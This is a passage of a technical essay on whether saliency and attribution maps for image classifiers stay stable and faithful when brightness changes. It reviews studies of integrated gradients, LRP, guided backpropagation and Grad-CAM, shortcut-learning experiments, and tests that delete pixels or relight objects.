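| PatternAttribution | yes |

Guided backpropagation is a modified gradient. PatternAttribution is a relative of LRP that derives its reference point from how the training data vary.

In the two-pixel example, a shift of −1 makes each pixel −0.6, and the second network computes $2a-b+1$, which is still 0.4. Input times gradient now gives −1.2 and 0.6, the same values as a white baseline, because zero now represents white instead of black. MNIST digits are white on black, so after the shift a fully white stroke has the value zero and gets no attribution, and the background receives all of it.

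The black baseline passed because Kindermans and colleagues defined it as the lowest pixel value after the shift, so it moved along with the pictures. It failed when they used a shift that differed from pixel to pixel. They added a checkerboard to every digit in one test and a faint drawing of a cat in another, again adjusting the biases so that the outputs stayed the same. Integrated gradients then showed the checkerboard or the cat with both baselines. Of the attribution methods they tested, only PatternAttribution was unaffected.

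These failures are easy to fix if the shift is known. If the baseline receives the same shift as the picture, then $(x+m)-(x'+m)=x-x'$, and integrated gradients gives the same map for any $m$, including the cat. Kindermans and colleagues also note that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many of the methods, though they don't regard that as a general solution. The experiment proves that some maps depend on an arbitrary convention for storing pixels. It doesn't measure how much a brighter photograph alters a map, because the classifier's biases were adjusted to cancel the shift, whereas they stay fixed when the lighting changes.

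### Maps of brightened and darkened photographs

Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, measured how changes in brightness affect attribution maps. They drew 500 ImageNet pictures at random and kept the 391 that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. They then shifted the brightness of each picture in equal steps from −95 to +95 on the 8-bit scale. They chose this range because the probability of the correct class had fallen by about 10 per cent, on average, at one or both ends. At +95, any brightness value above 160 clips.

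For every altered copy they recorded the probability of the correct class and the correlation between its map and the original's. Both give a curve $r(t)$, where $t$ is the change in brightness. They shifted each curve to start from 1 at $t=0$, averaged it over the range, and divided one average by the other:

$$A(r)=\frac{1}{190}\int_{-95}^{95}\big(r(t)+1-r(0)\big)\,dt,\qquad S=\frac{A(\text{map correlation})}{A(\text{class probability})}$$

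If the correlation averages 0.45 and the shifted probability 0.95, the stability ratio $S$ is 0.47. A value below 1 means the map changed more than the prediction. The same test was repeated for five other alterations, each over a range that reduced the class probability by a similar amount. The table includes three of them.

| Method | Brightness | Hue | Saturation | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
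| Input times gradient | 0.330 | 0.443 | 0.343 | 0.126 |
| Plain gradient | 0.468 | 0.442 | 0.354 | 0.127 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.478 | 0.636 | 0.546 | 0.209 |
| LRP, EpsilonGammaBox | 0.632 | 0.856 | 0.832 | 0.480 |
| LRP, EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.662 | 1.006 | 0.972 | 0.691 |
| LRP, EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.923 | 1.053 | 1.038 | 0.796 |
| Deconvolution | 0.975 | 1.014 | 0.975 | 0.434 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.005 | 1.028 | 0.994 | 0.819 |

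The top two rows show that multiplying the gradient by the pixel value has almost no effect on stability under changes of hue or rotation and very little under changes of saturation, but lowers the score from 0.468 to 0.330 under changes of brightness, as the algebra for an offset predicts. The plain gradient has no multiplier but still scores only 0.468, so much of the instability must come from gradients that themselves change with brightness.

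The LRP variants EpsilonPlusFlat and EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat differ only in the convolutional layers, where the first follows only positive contributions and the second weighs positive contributions against negative ones. This difference changes the score from 0.662 to 0.923. Knowing only that a team used LRP therefore tells a reader little about how the team's maps react to light.

Tětková and Hansen regard unstable maps as a serious problem, because pictures taken in different light can cause such changes unintentionally. They assume that if the class stays the same, the map should keep pointing to the same part of the object. It is reasonable to want a network to work this way, but a map has to describe what the network actually does. If a classifier recognises a bird by its plumage in good light and by its outline in poor light, a faithful map must change too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026),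 a study of networks that diagnose malaria, found that the stability of the maps fell together with the networks' confidence as noise increased, which suggests that some of the change comes from the network. A low $S$ could result from such changes or from noise in the attribution method.

Tětková and Hansen also asked whether training on altered images makes maps steadier. They compared the ResNet-50 in the table, which they had trained with TrivialAugment (randomly chosen edits of random strength), with one they had trained without it. The two classified 80.28 and 79.89 per cent of ImageNet's validation images correctly, and the difference in $S$ for brightness was negligible. This is limited evidence against augmentation, because both networks had also trained with random crops, flips, erased patches and mixtures of images, so the comparison tests only the effect of adding TrivialAugment.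 $S$ is also a ratio, so it stays the same if training steadies the maps and the predictions in equal proportion. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) directly trains a network to keep its maps consistent, but under geometric changes such as rotation.

### Why guided backpropagation hardly moves

Guided backpropagation is the most stable method in the table but also one of the least faithful, and the same property explains both.

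During the backward pass, an ordinary gradient gets through a ReLU unit if the unit was on. Guided backpropagation adds a condition: the gradient arriving from above must be positive as well. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, write the rule as

$$T=\mathbb{1}[y>0]\;\mathbb{1}[R>0]\;R$$

where $y$ is the input to the unit, $R$ the gradient from above, $T$ what passes on, and each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

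They then studied a small convolutional network with random weights, which had not been trained to recognise any class. For a given patch of a picture, the active filters all have a positive dot product with the patch, so each points at least slightly in the patch's direction and otherwise at random. The gradient is a weighted sum of these filters. With ordinary gradients, about half the weights are negative, so the shared direction cancels and noise remains. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the random parts average out and leave the shared direction, which is the patch itself. With enough filters, the map is approximately a copy of the picture, $s(x)\approx x$, whichever class it is computed for. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, roughly a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1.

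Trained networks behave much the same way. Nie and colleagues tested a trained VGG-16 on a photograph of a tabby cat and found that the guided map was almost identical for the top class and for randomly chosen classes, while the plain gradient map changed greatly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, introduced a related test that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones. Guided backpropagation's map stayed similar throughout the replacement, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that the method is essentially an edge detector.

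An edge detector is bound to be stable under a change of brightness, because adding 50 to every pixel value in a photograph leaves its outlines in place, except where values clip. The score of 1.005 therefore mostly measures how well those outlines survive the change.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) think the verdict is too harsh. Most ImageNet pictures show one centred object, so even a random network may produce a map that outlines it. Similar maps from trained and random networks therefore prove little about the method. They tested this with pictures of two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network for which only one of the two determined the label. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one, so its maps do depend on the network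 to some extent. But this doesn't make a map's stability more informative for a photograph of a single object, where the outlines in the picture largely match those of the evidence the network uses.

To check faithfulness, Tětková and Hansen blackened the pixels ranked highest in each map, up to a fifth of the picture, and measured how fast the probability of the correct class fell. All three forms of LRP did well, while guided backpropagation and deconvolution scored low. The test is itself affected by brightness, because blackening a pixel that is already black changes nothing, so a map that correctly highlights a dark tyre does not raise its score by doing so.

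LRP's stability is also somewhat suspect. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) includes a map from one version of LRP that still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of the network's weights were randomized.

### Vision transformers and Grad-CAM

Tětková and Hansen tested only convolutional networks and left out Grad-CAM. Tredowicz and colleagues included Grad-CAM and tested a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, but changed the brightness much less. ViT-B/16 cuts a picture into patches and combines them through attention, which computes how much each patch should draw on every other. The team multiplied the brightness of 43 pictures of beagles and 49 of school buses by 0.9 or 1.1, roughly a third of a stop either way, and kept the cases in which the predicted class stayed the same. For each attribution method, they compared the highest-ranked region, about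 a quarter of the picture, before and after the change. They measured overlap as the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match and two random regions would reach about 0.14.

| Method | Overlap after brightness change | Overlap after faint noise | Extra decisions changed by replacing the region (beagle, bus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 0.96–0.98 | 0.90–0.93 | 72, 74 points |
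| Chefer's relevance | 0.91–0.95 | 0.79 | 71, 43 points |
| Attention rollout | 0.86–0.87 | 0.94 | 15, 3 points |
| Grad-CAM | 0.84–0.91 | 0.66–0.69 | 14, 9 points |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67–0.74 | 0.58–0.61 | 50, 37 points |

LeGrad and Chefer's relevance both combine attention with gradients. Attention rollout multiplies the attention of successive layers and ignores the class. For the last column, the team replaced the highlighted region with pixels from a picture of something else, which avoids the difficulty with black pixels. They then counted how often the decision changed and subtracted the count for a region of the same shape elsewhere.

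Integrated gradients was again among the least stable methods, even though the change of light was barely visible. Part of the reason may be the baseline, here the mean colour, because the method multiplies gradients by each pixel value's distance from it. A red value of 0.50 is 0.015 above the mean. Brightening the picture by a tenth raises the value to 0.55 and more than quadruples that distance, to 0.065. Darkening by a tenth puts the value below the mean and reverses the multiplier's sign. But faint noise, which hardly affects these distances on average, disturbed the maps even more, so unsteady gradients probably matter at least as much.

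The last column shows that stability and faithfulness don't always go together. Integrated gradients changed most under brightness edits, yet the regions it highlighted mattered far more to the network's decisions than those highlighted by Grad-CAM or attention rollout. *EvalAttAI* (2023) makes the more general point that a map's consistency doesn't show how important its pixels are to the model. A method can still do well on both measures, as LeGrad did best on brightness and better than the other four on replacement. The comparison covers two classes and one network, with brightness edits to finished files. ImageNet-ES, which has the same pictures taken at 27 camera settings, would allow a similar test with real noise and clipping.

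The steadiness of Grad-CAM maps depends heavily on the type of network. Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 attribution methods on eight networks and measured how much a map can change when the picture changes slightly. Lower scores mean steadier maps. Grad-CAM scored 0.27 on ResNet-50 and 1.94 on ViT-B/16, but 0.20 on Swin-B, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows. On ViT-B/16, attention rollout was the steadiest method at 0.09, but its strongest pixel fell within the box around the object in only 64 per cent of pictures, compared with 61 per cent for a random pixel.

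*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) presents a revised form of integrated gradients that was, on average, about 55 times as stable as the next-best method when small random noise was added to ImageNet pictures. Random noise is a poor substitute for a change in lighting, because it changes each pixel independently, while a change in brightness shifts them all together. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, independent random changes of up to 0.1 typically shift the average pixel value by only about 0.00015. The method's advantage also held for directions of change that the researchers chose to be as harmful as possible, so it may well extend to brightness, but a uniform shift in exposure would be a simple and more direct test.

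## Whether a heat map on the object shows reliance on its structure

In a well-known but apocryphal story, researchers train a neural network to find tanks hidden in a forest. It sorts their photographs perfectly but fails in the field. The photographs with tanks were all taken on sunny days and the ones without on cloudy days, so the network had learned to tell sunny skies from cloudy ones. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, at the company Aligned AI, recreated this setup by collecting pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days and fine-tuning CLIP on them.

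The new classifier separated its training pictures perfectly. Leask and colleagues then ran it on similar pictures in which the light predicted the presence of a tank less reliably, and ranked 30 of them by its confidence that they showed a tank. The "tank" half of the ranking contained more pictures without a tank than with one. They conclude that the classifier relied on brightness. That is plausible, though sunny days also bring sharper shadows and bluer skies. A more direct test would have been to darken a photograph of a tank and change nothing else.

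What exposed the fault was a set of pictures in which tanks and sunshine no longer went together. Many people would have drawn an attribution map instead, and if it lit up on the tank, they would have trusted the classifier. Written out, their reasoning is:

1. The map is faithful, so the highlighted pixels are the ones that affect the output.
2. The highlighted pixels lie on the object.
3. What the network uses there is the object's shape or parts, not its brightness.
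4. The network still uses them when the light changes.
5. Therefore the network relies on the object's structure.

Looking at the map only checks whether the highlighted pixels lie on the object. Everything else needs separate evidence.

### A light meter with a perfect map

A very simple "tank detector" shows how the reasoning can fail even with a faithful map. It averages all $n$ pixels of a picture and answers "tank" if the average is above 0.2:

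$$f(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-0.2$$

This is just a light meter. Shuffling the pixels into a random order wouldn't change its answer.

Suppose a pale tank with a value of 0.8 fills a quarter of the picture, and the dark forest around it has a value of 0.1. The average is 0.275, so the detector correctly answers "tank". Input times gradient gives each pixel $x_i/n$, which is exactly what that pixel adds to the score. The tank's pixels add 0.2 of the 0.275, so 73 per cent of the attribution falls on that quarter of the picture. The map is faithful and falls mostly on the tank, even though the detector does not use the tank's shape.

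The plain gradient would have revealed the problem here, because it is $1/n$ everywhere and so produces a flat map, but real networks are rarely this easy to interpret.

### Classifiers that learned to use lightness

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) built a controlled version of the tank problem. They took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and described each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. They then adjusted the lightness of each picture to match one of three fixed distributions, with averages of 0.33 (dark), 0.5 (normal) and 0.67 (bright).

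In one training set, lightness partly predicted the class: half of the animals were dark, half of the vehicles were bright, and the rest were normal. In another, a quarter of each class was dark and a quarter bright, so lightness was uninformative. A third set had only normal pictures. The table gives the AUROC times 100, the percent chance of ranking a random vehicle as more vehicle-like than a random animal, so guessing would score 50.

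| Training pictures | Tested where lightness hints at the class | Tested where lightness is uninformative | Tested at normal lightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness hints at the class | 96.77 | 64.29 | 87.02 |
| Lightness is uninformative | 89.18 | 89.14 | 89.55 |
| Normal lightness only | 87.51 | 87.71 | 89.83 |

A classifier using lightness alone would score 87.5 on the first test, because a randomly drawn vehicle is brighter than a randomly drawn animal three times out of four and equally bright otherwise. The networks in the top row combined lightness with what they had learned about the objects, and did very well until the images included bright animals and dark vehicles.

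These networks scored 87.02 at normal lightness, so they could still tell animals from vehicles by other features when lightness was held constant. This matters for the premise that a network uses the same evidence in any light. A faithful map of a dog at normal lightness might correctly lie on the dog, even though the same network could call a brightened copy of the picture a vehicle. Because a map describes only one picture, it cannot by itself show what the network relies on across many.

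Clark and colleagues then checked whether maps could reveal which networks had learned the shortcut. They used integrated gradients, its close relative Gradient SHAP, two forms of LRP (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), and deconvolution, which passes only positive signals back through the network. From each map they computed the relative importance of lightness, where $a^H$, $a^L$ and $a^S$ are a pixel's attributions for hue, lightness and saturation:

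$$\mathrm{RIL}=\frac{\sum_i|a_i^L|}{\frac13\sum_i\big(|a_i^H|+|a_i^L|+|a_i^S|\big)}$$

A value of 1 means that lightness received as much importance as the average channel.

With every method except deconvolution, brightening a test picture raised this number and darkening it lowered the number, regardless of the network's training set. The same happened when Clark and colleagues used the raw pixel values as the map. The gap between dark and bright pictures was wider for networks that had learned the shortcut, especially with LRP-αβ, but this effect of training was much smaller than the effect of the test picture's lightness.

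As in the earlier two-pixel example, multiplying by the pixel value could produce this pattern by itself. Suppose all three channels have equal gradients, and hue and saturation are both 0.3. With input times gradient, raising the lightness from 0.33 to 0.67 raises the RIL from 1.07 to 1.58.

Deconvolution came closest to the desired behavior, because its maps changed with lightness only for networks that had learned the shortcut. In those networks, both darkening and brightening slightly raised the importance of lightness. However, Deconvolution isn't an obvious choice, because it did poorly when Tětková and Hansen tested faithfulness by blackening pixels.

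### A logo that every map marks

The lightness measure shows which colour channel a heat map emphasises, but not which part of the picture it highlights. Clark and colleagues tested this second question by adding a pale, translucent logo to pictures of cats and dogs. The logo appeared on 80 per cent of the dog pictures and 20 per cent of the cat pictures in one training set, on half of each in another, and on none in a third.

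The networks that could use the logo as a hint did use it, scoring 92.3 on matching pictures but 79.0 once the logo was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on pictures where the logo was equally common on both animals scored about 89 on all three test sets. If maps show what a network has learned to rely on, the two groups' maps should look different.

The table shows the average importance of a pixel in the logo, divided by the average for the whole picture. All values are for cat pictures with the logo added.

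| Method | Logo hinted at the class in training | Logo equally common | No logo in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter, no network | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the logo, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2. Across all networks and pictures, the presence of the logo explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation, depending on the method. Whether the logo had hinted at the class during training or been equally common across classes explained only 2 or 3 per cent. The averages differ in the expected direction, but the two groups overlap so much that a single map is almost useless for telling which kind of network produced it.

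It is less clear that the maps are unfaithful. They gave the logo the most importance for networks trained without it, but the logo also lowered those networks' score from 89.8 to 87.1 when it appeared on half of the pictures. A feature can affect a network's output even if the network never learned to use it as a clue.

A network trained with equally common logos may also benefit from using the logo's pixels. If the logo brightens a dog's ear, the network can estimate the logo's strength from the pixels around the ear and subtract its effect. Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor because it doesn't predict the class by itself but helps remove interference from a feature that does. They dropped the signs from the maps, so a pixel that cancels the logo looks the same as one that counts as evidence for "dog". The logo results are therefore better evidence that a highlighted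 area may not be a learned shortcut than that the maps misrepresent what the network uses.

A more serious failure appeared when Clark and colleagues retrained the networks on the same pictures with black stored as 1 and white as 0. The networks classified about as well as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the logo now lowered the importance of its area, even for the networks that depended on it. Integrated gradients did the same in two of the three training conditions. The pale logo's pixel values were now close to zero, so the multiplier shrank, much as it did for the white digits in the experiment by Kindermans and colleagues. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still marked the logo more strongly.

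The study is limited by its small networks, which had only three convolutional layers and chose between two classes. It used each method's default settings, because tuning usually requires already knowing the right answer, and it didn't include the plain gradient or Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε are all closely related to input times gradient, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Clark and colleagues did not measure how much importance fell on the animals themselves, and they acknowledge that it may sometimes have exceeded the importance that fell on the logo. Nobody appears to have published a reply or a replication with larger networks.

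### Reset weights and shuffled labels

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM did better in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Both maps changed substantially in the test described earlier, which randomizes the weights from the output down. The results for the logo and for lightness may therefore not apply to them.

The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the signs of the attributions were kept. With random weights in several blocks of the network, the shape of a bird was still visible in the map, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions stayed fairly similar. With the signs kept, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers had random weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to random weights. Much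 of the information about the network in such a map may therefore be in the signs, which people often drop to make the picture easier to read.

In another test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, the researchers shuffled the labels of a set of handwritten digits and trained a network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of the labels. The network did no better than chance on new digits, but heat maps from integrated gradients still traced the digits' shapes. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate one. A heat map can therefore outline an object neatly even when the network has learned nothing general about the object's shape.

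### Planted faults

Heat maps can reveal some shortcuts. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird in a training set against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network correctly classified 97 per cent of backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned the shortcut. Most of the 15 attribution methods they tested gave the background a good deal of importance.

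People still had trouble using the maps. Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 participants to rate how ready a dog classifier was to sell, on a scale from 1 to 5. With maps from the plain gradient, the median rating was 4 for a sound network and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both. When the network had other faults, such as a random top layer, participants rejected it mainly because its answers were wrong, not because of the maps.

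A later study used shortcuts that are harder to spot. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class, $j$. To verify that a network relied on the addition, they took pictures it did not assign to $j$, added the signal $c$, and measured how often the answer changed to $j$:

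$$\mathrm{SC}=P\big[\hat y(x+c)=j\ \big|\ \hat y(x)\neq j\big]$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class. A network counted as relying on the signal if this score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

The maps marked the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dog pictures, Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated photographs score below 0.005. Depending on the method, the average similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for normal ones. The difference was larger on X-rays of hands, at 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for normal ones. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

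That failure suggests that heat maps may also miss a classifier's reliance on exposure, which resembles the blur more than the tag. A heat map can highlight a tag because the tag has edges and occupies a distinct area. Overexposure affects the object and its surroundings at once, so there is no particular area for the map to highlight.

At least one kind of heat map does track what the network has learned when the shortcut is small and local. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch that the network learned to associate with "dog" and varied how common the patch was in training. As it became more common, the network misclassified more patched ships as dogs, and more of the highest-ranked pixels fell inside the patch. This doesn't contradict the result from Clark and colleagues, who tested different methods, because this method links a prediction to the training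 pictures that influenced it.

### Confident answers from 50 pixels

Even a faithful map that lies on the object doesn't establish that the network uses a shape. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest set of pixels $S$ that is enough for a confident answer:

$$f_c(x_S)\ge\tau$$

Here $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$, $x_S$ is the picture with every pixel outside $S$ replaced by the average colour, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.99. Their software removes the pixel whose absence lowers the confidence least, then repeats this with the remaining pixels.

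On CIFAR-10, the average set contained less than 5 per cent of the picture's 1,024 pixels, or about 50. A person looking at these pixels sees scattered coloured dots and no recognisable object. When Carter and colleagues kept 5 per cent of each test picture, three types of network classified the dots as accurately as the full pictures, and with slightly higher confidence. The researchers use the term overinterpretation for cases where a network's strong evidence for a class comes from pixels that mean nothing to people.

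If many of those dots lie on a ship, a smoothed heat map could show a warm patch there, and a viewer would naturally assume the network had recognised the hull.

One objection is that the result is an artifact of the search. The search selects pixels for the confidence they produce, much as the search for scaling factors did with random noise, and a nearly empty picture is far from anything in the training set. The selected pixels also depended heavily on the network used to select them. One ResNet18 classified its own selections correctly 94.8 per cent of the time, but a second network of the same design classified them correctly only 25.8 per cent of the time.

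Carter and colleagues answer part of this objection by training new networks on only the selected pixels. These networks did nearly as well on the selected pixels of new test pictures, so the pixels contain patterns that hold across the dataset. However, the software chose the pixels to support the original network's answer, so their positions alone may reveal the class. The experiment shows that a network can be confident when no shape is visible, but not that it ignores shapes when they are present. It also doesn't separate brightness from colour, because the selected pixels keep their original colours.

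### Deleting and inserting pixels

The blackening test that Tětková and Hansen used is a form of deletion. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, pair deletion with insertion, which starts from a black or blurred picture and restores the pixels in order of importance. Either way, the result is the area under the curve of the class probability $p$, where $s$ is the share of pixels changed so far:

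$$A=\int_0^1 p(s)\,ds$$

If the probability starts at 0.9 and falls steadily to zero over the first fifth of the pixels, the area is 0.09. If it falls steadily to zero over the whole picture, the area is 0.45. A good map should give a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

The main objection to the deletion and insertion tests is that the edited pictures are out-of-distribution. Training photographs rarely contain black patches, so the probability may drop because of the patches and not because of what they hide. The network may even classify a patch as an object. On one picture, Nieradzik and colleagues found that the two tests ranked different heat maps of the same network first.

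They propose much fainter edits. They alter every pixel slightly, in the direction that most damages the network's answer, then undo the changes in the order given by the map. With a good map, this should restore the answer quickly. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture, was the best of 16 methods by this measure. These edits stay closer to real photographs, but they are adversarial, and Kang and colleagues found that adversarial pictures produce unusually large features.

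Another weakness of deletion, whatever the filler, is that it tests where the evidence is but not what it consists of. In the light-meter example, blackening the tank lowers the average brightness from 0.275 to 0.075, which changes the detector's answer to "no tank". The map therefore passes the test, even though the detector uses only brightness.

Scrambling the pixels inside the object would be more informative, since it destroys their arrangement but keeps their brightness. The light meter's score would not change, which rules out reliance on structure. A drop in the score would be weaker evidence of such reliance, because a scrambled patch is also unlike the training pictures.

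### Changing the light and keeping the shape

A relighting test changes the brightness of the image but not the shape of the object. The lamp changes in strength or direction while the object, camera and background stay in place.

The predicted class is a crude measure for this test, because it can stay the same while the evidence nearly disappears. The margin is more sensitive. It is the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the others:

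$$m=z_{y}-\max_{k\neq y}z_k$$

If a classifier's margin for a teapot is 3.0 with the lamp in front, 2.6 with the lamp at the side and −0.5 with the lamp behind it, the classifier misclassifies the teapot only when the lamp is behind it.

A steady margin doesn't prove that the network uses shape, since it could also come from the object's colour, a printed label or the table underneath. A falling margin doesn't prove reliance on brightness either, because a lamp behind a teapot may hide the spout. The test is more useful when combined with one that replaces the teapot with another object of similar size and brightness.

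The dark and bright test pictures in the lightness study come close to a relighting test, because they keep the objects and their positions. They exposed the shortcut, with scores of 64 and 89 for networks whose heat maps looked much alike. But editing finished files adds no new shadows. The camera tests described earlier don't provide a relighting test either, since ImageNet-ES uses flat pictures and the renderings by Alcorn and colleagues kept the lamp overhead.

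### Networks with a known shortcut

How much any of these tests proves is hard to judge without trying it on networks whose reliance on exposure is known. Researchers can train two control models for this, one on pictures in which exposure predicts the class and one on pictures in which it doesn't. Before anyone looks at the heat maps, the models' behaviour should confirm that they differ in their reliance on exposure, as behavioural tests did for the controls used by Adebayo and colleagues and Clark and colleagues.

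The controls give a number for the strength of the evidence. Let $M$ be the observation that the map lies on the object. Its value as evidence is the ratio

$$\frac{P(M\mid\text{relies on structure})}{P(M\mid\text{relies on brightness})}$$

If 90 per cent of the maps lie on the object for the control without the shortcut, and 80 per cent for the control with it, a map on the object is 1.125 times as likely without the shortcut. If structure and brightness seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing such a map should raise the probability of structure from 50 to 53 per cent. If a relighting test gives the same result for 90 per cent of pictures with one control and 10 per cent with the other, the ratio is 9, and the probability should rise from 50 to 90 per cent.

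Some newer methods include such comparisons. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance, compares the rankings of three models over a whole dataset, and applies a statistical test for chance. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) extends the method to single pictures and to several shortcuts in one dataset. Since the models receive the same pictures, a bright logo should raise its blocks in all the rankings, and researchers can focus on how the rankings differ. Because blocks describe locations, these methods may still miss a shortcut that covers the whole picture.

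### An overexposed teapot, step by step

Suppose a classifier labels an overexposed photograph of a white teapot on a dark table as "teapot" with a confidence of 0.92, and the highlighted area of the attribution map closely matches the teapot. Several tests together can show whether the classifier relies on the teapot's structure.

The first step is to check what structure the photograph still contains. If 70 per cent of the teapot's pixels have clipped to white, most of the shading is gone, but the outline still stands out against the table, and the classifier could be using it. If the table had clipped as well, there would be no outline left, and the classifier would have to be using something else to answer correctly.

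Next, we replace the highlighted area with pieces of other photographs, and do the same with an area of equal size elsewhere. If the probability of "teapot" falls by an average of 0.6 after the first edit and 0.1 after the second, the map correctly shows where the evidence lies. If both edits have the same effect, the map isn't a useful guide, but the remaining tests don't depend on it.

Then we photograph the teapot again in normal light without moving it. We also swap it for a white bowl of similar size and overexpose the bowl as in the original photograph.

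| Teapot in normal light | Overexposed bowl | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "teapot" | another class | the classifier uses the teapot's outline or parts, or some other detail that the bowl lacks |
| "teapot" | "teapot" | it uses something the scenes share, such as the table or a pale, rounded shape |
| another class | "teapot" | it uses the excess brightness |
| another class | another class | it uses the teapot's structure together with the light, or a feature that neither test isolates |

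The first row is the hoped-for result, but a maker's mark on the teapot could also produce it. Covering the spout and handle, or scrambling the pixels inside the outline, would help show whether the classifier relies on the teapot's structure. Moving the lamp would show whether the answer also holds under other shadows.

We then run the same tests on two control models, one trained on photographs in which only the teapots are overexposed and one trained with the same exposures for every class. If the first model classifies the bowl as a teapot and the second doesn't, the swap can detect this shortcut. If both models produce a heat map that highlights the teapot, the original map was no evidence against the shortcut.

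One teapot and one bowl could still mislead us, so we finally test many objects. We photograph 200 other things that the classifier doesn't call teapots, then retake the photographs two stops brighter. If 180 of them become "teapot", the score defined by Adebayo and colleagues is 0.9, and the classifier treats overexposure as a sign of teapots. If 60 change class but only four become "teapot", the extra light has damaged the evidence but doesn't specifically indicate teapots.
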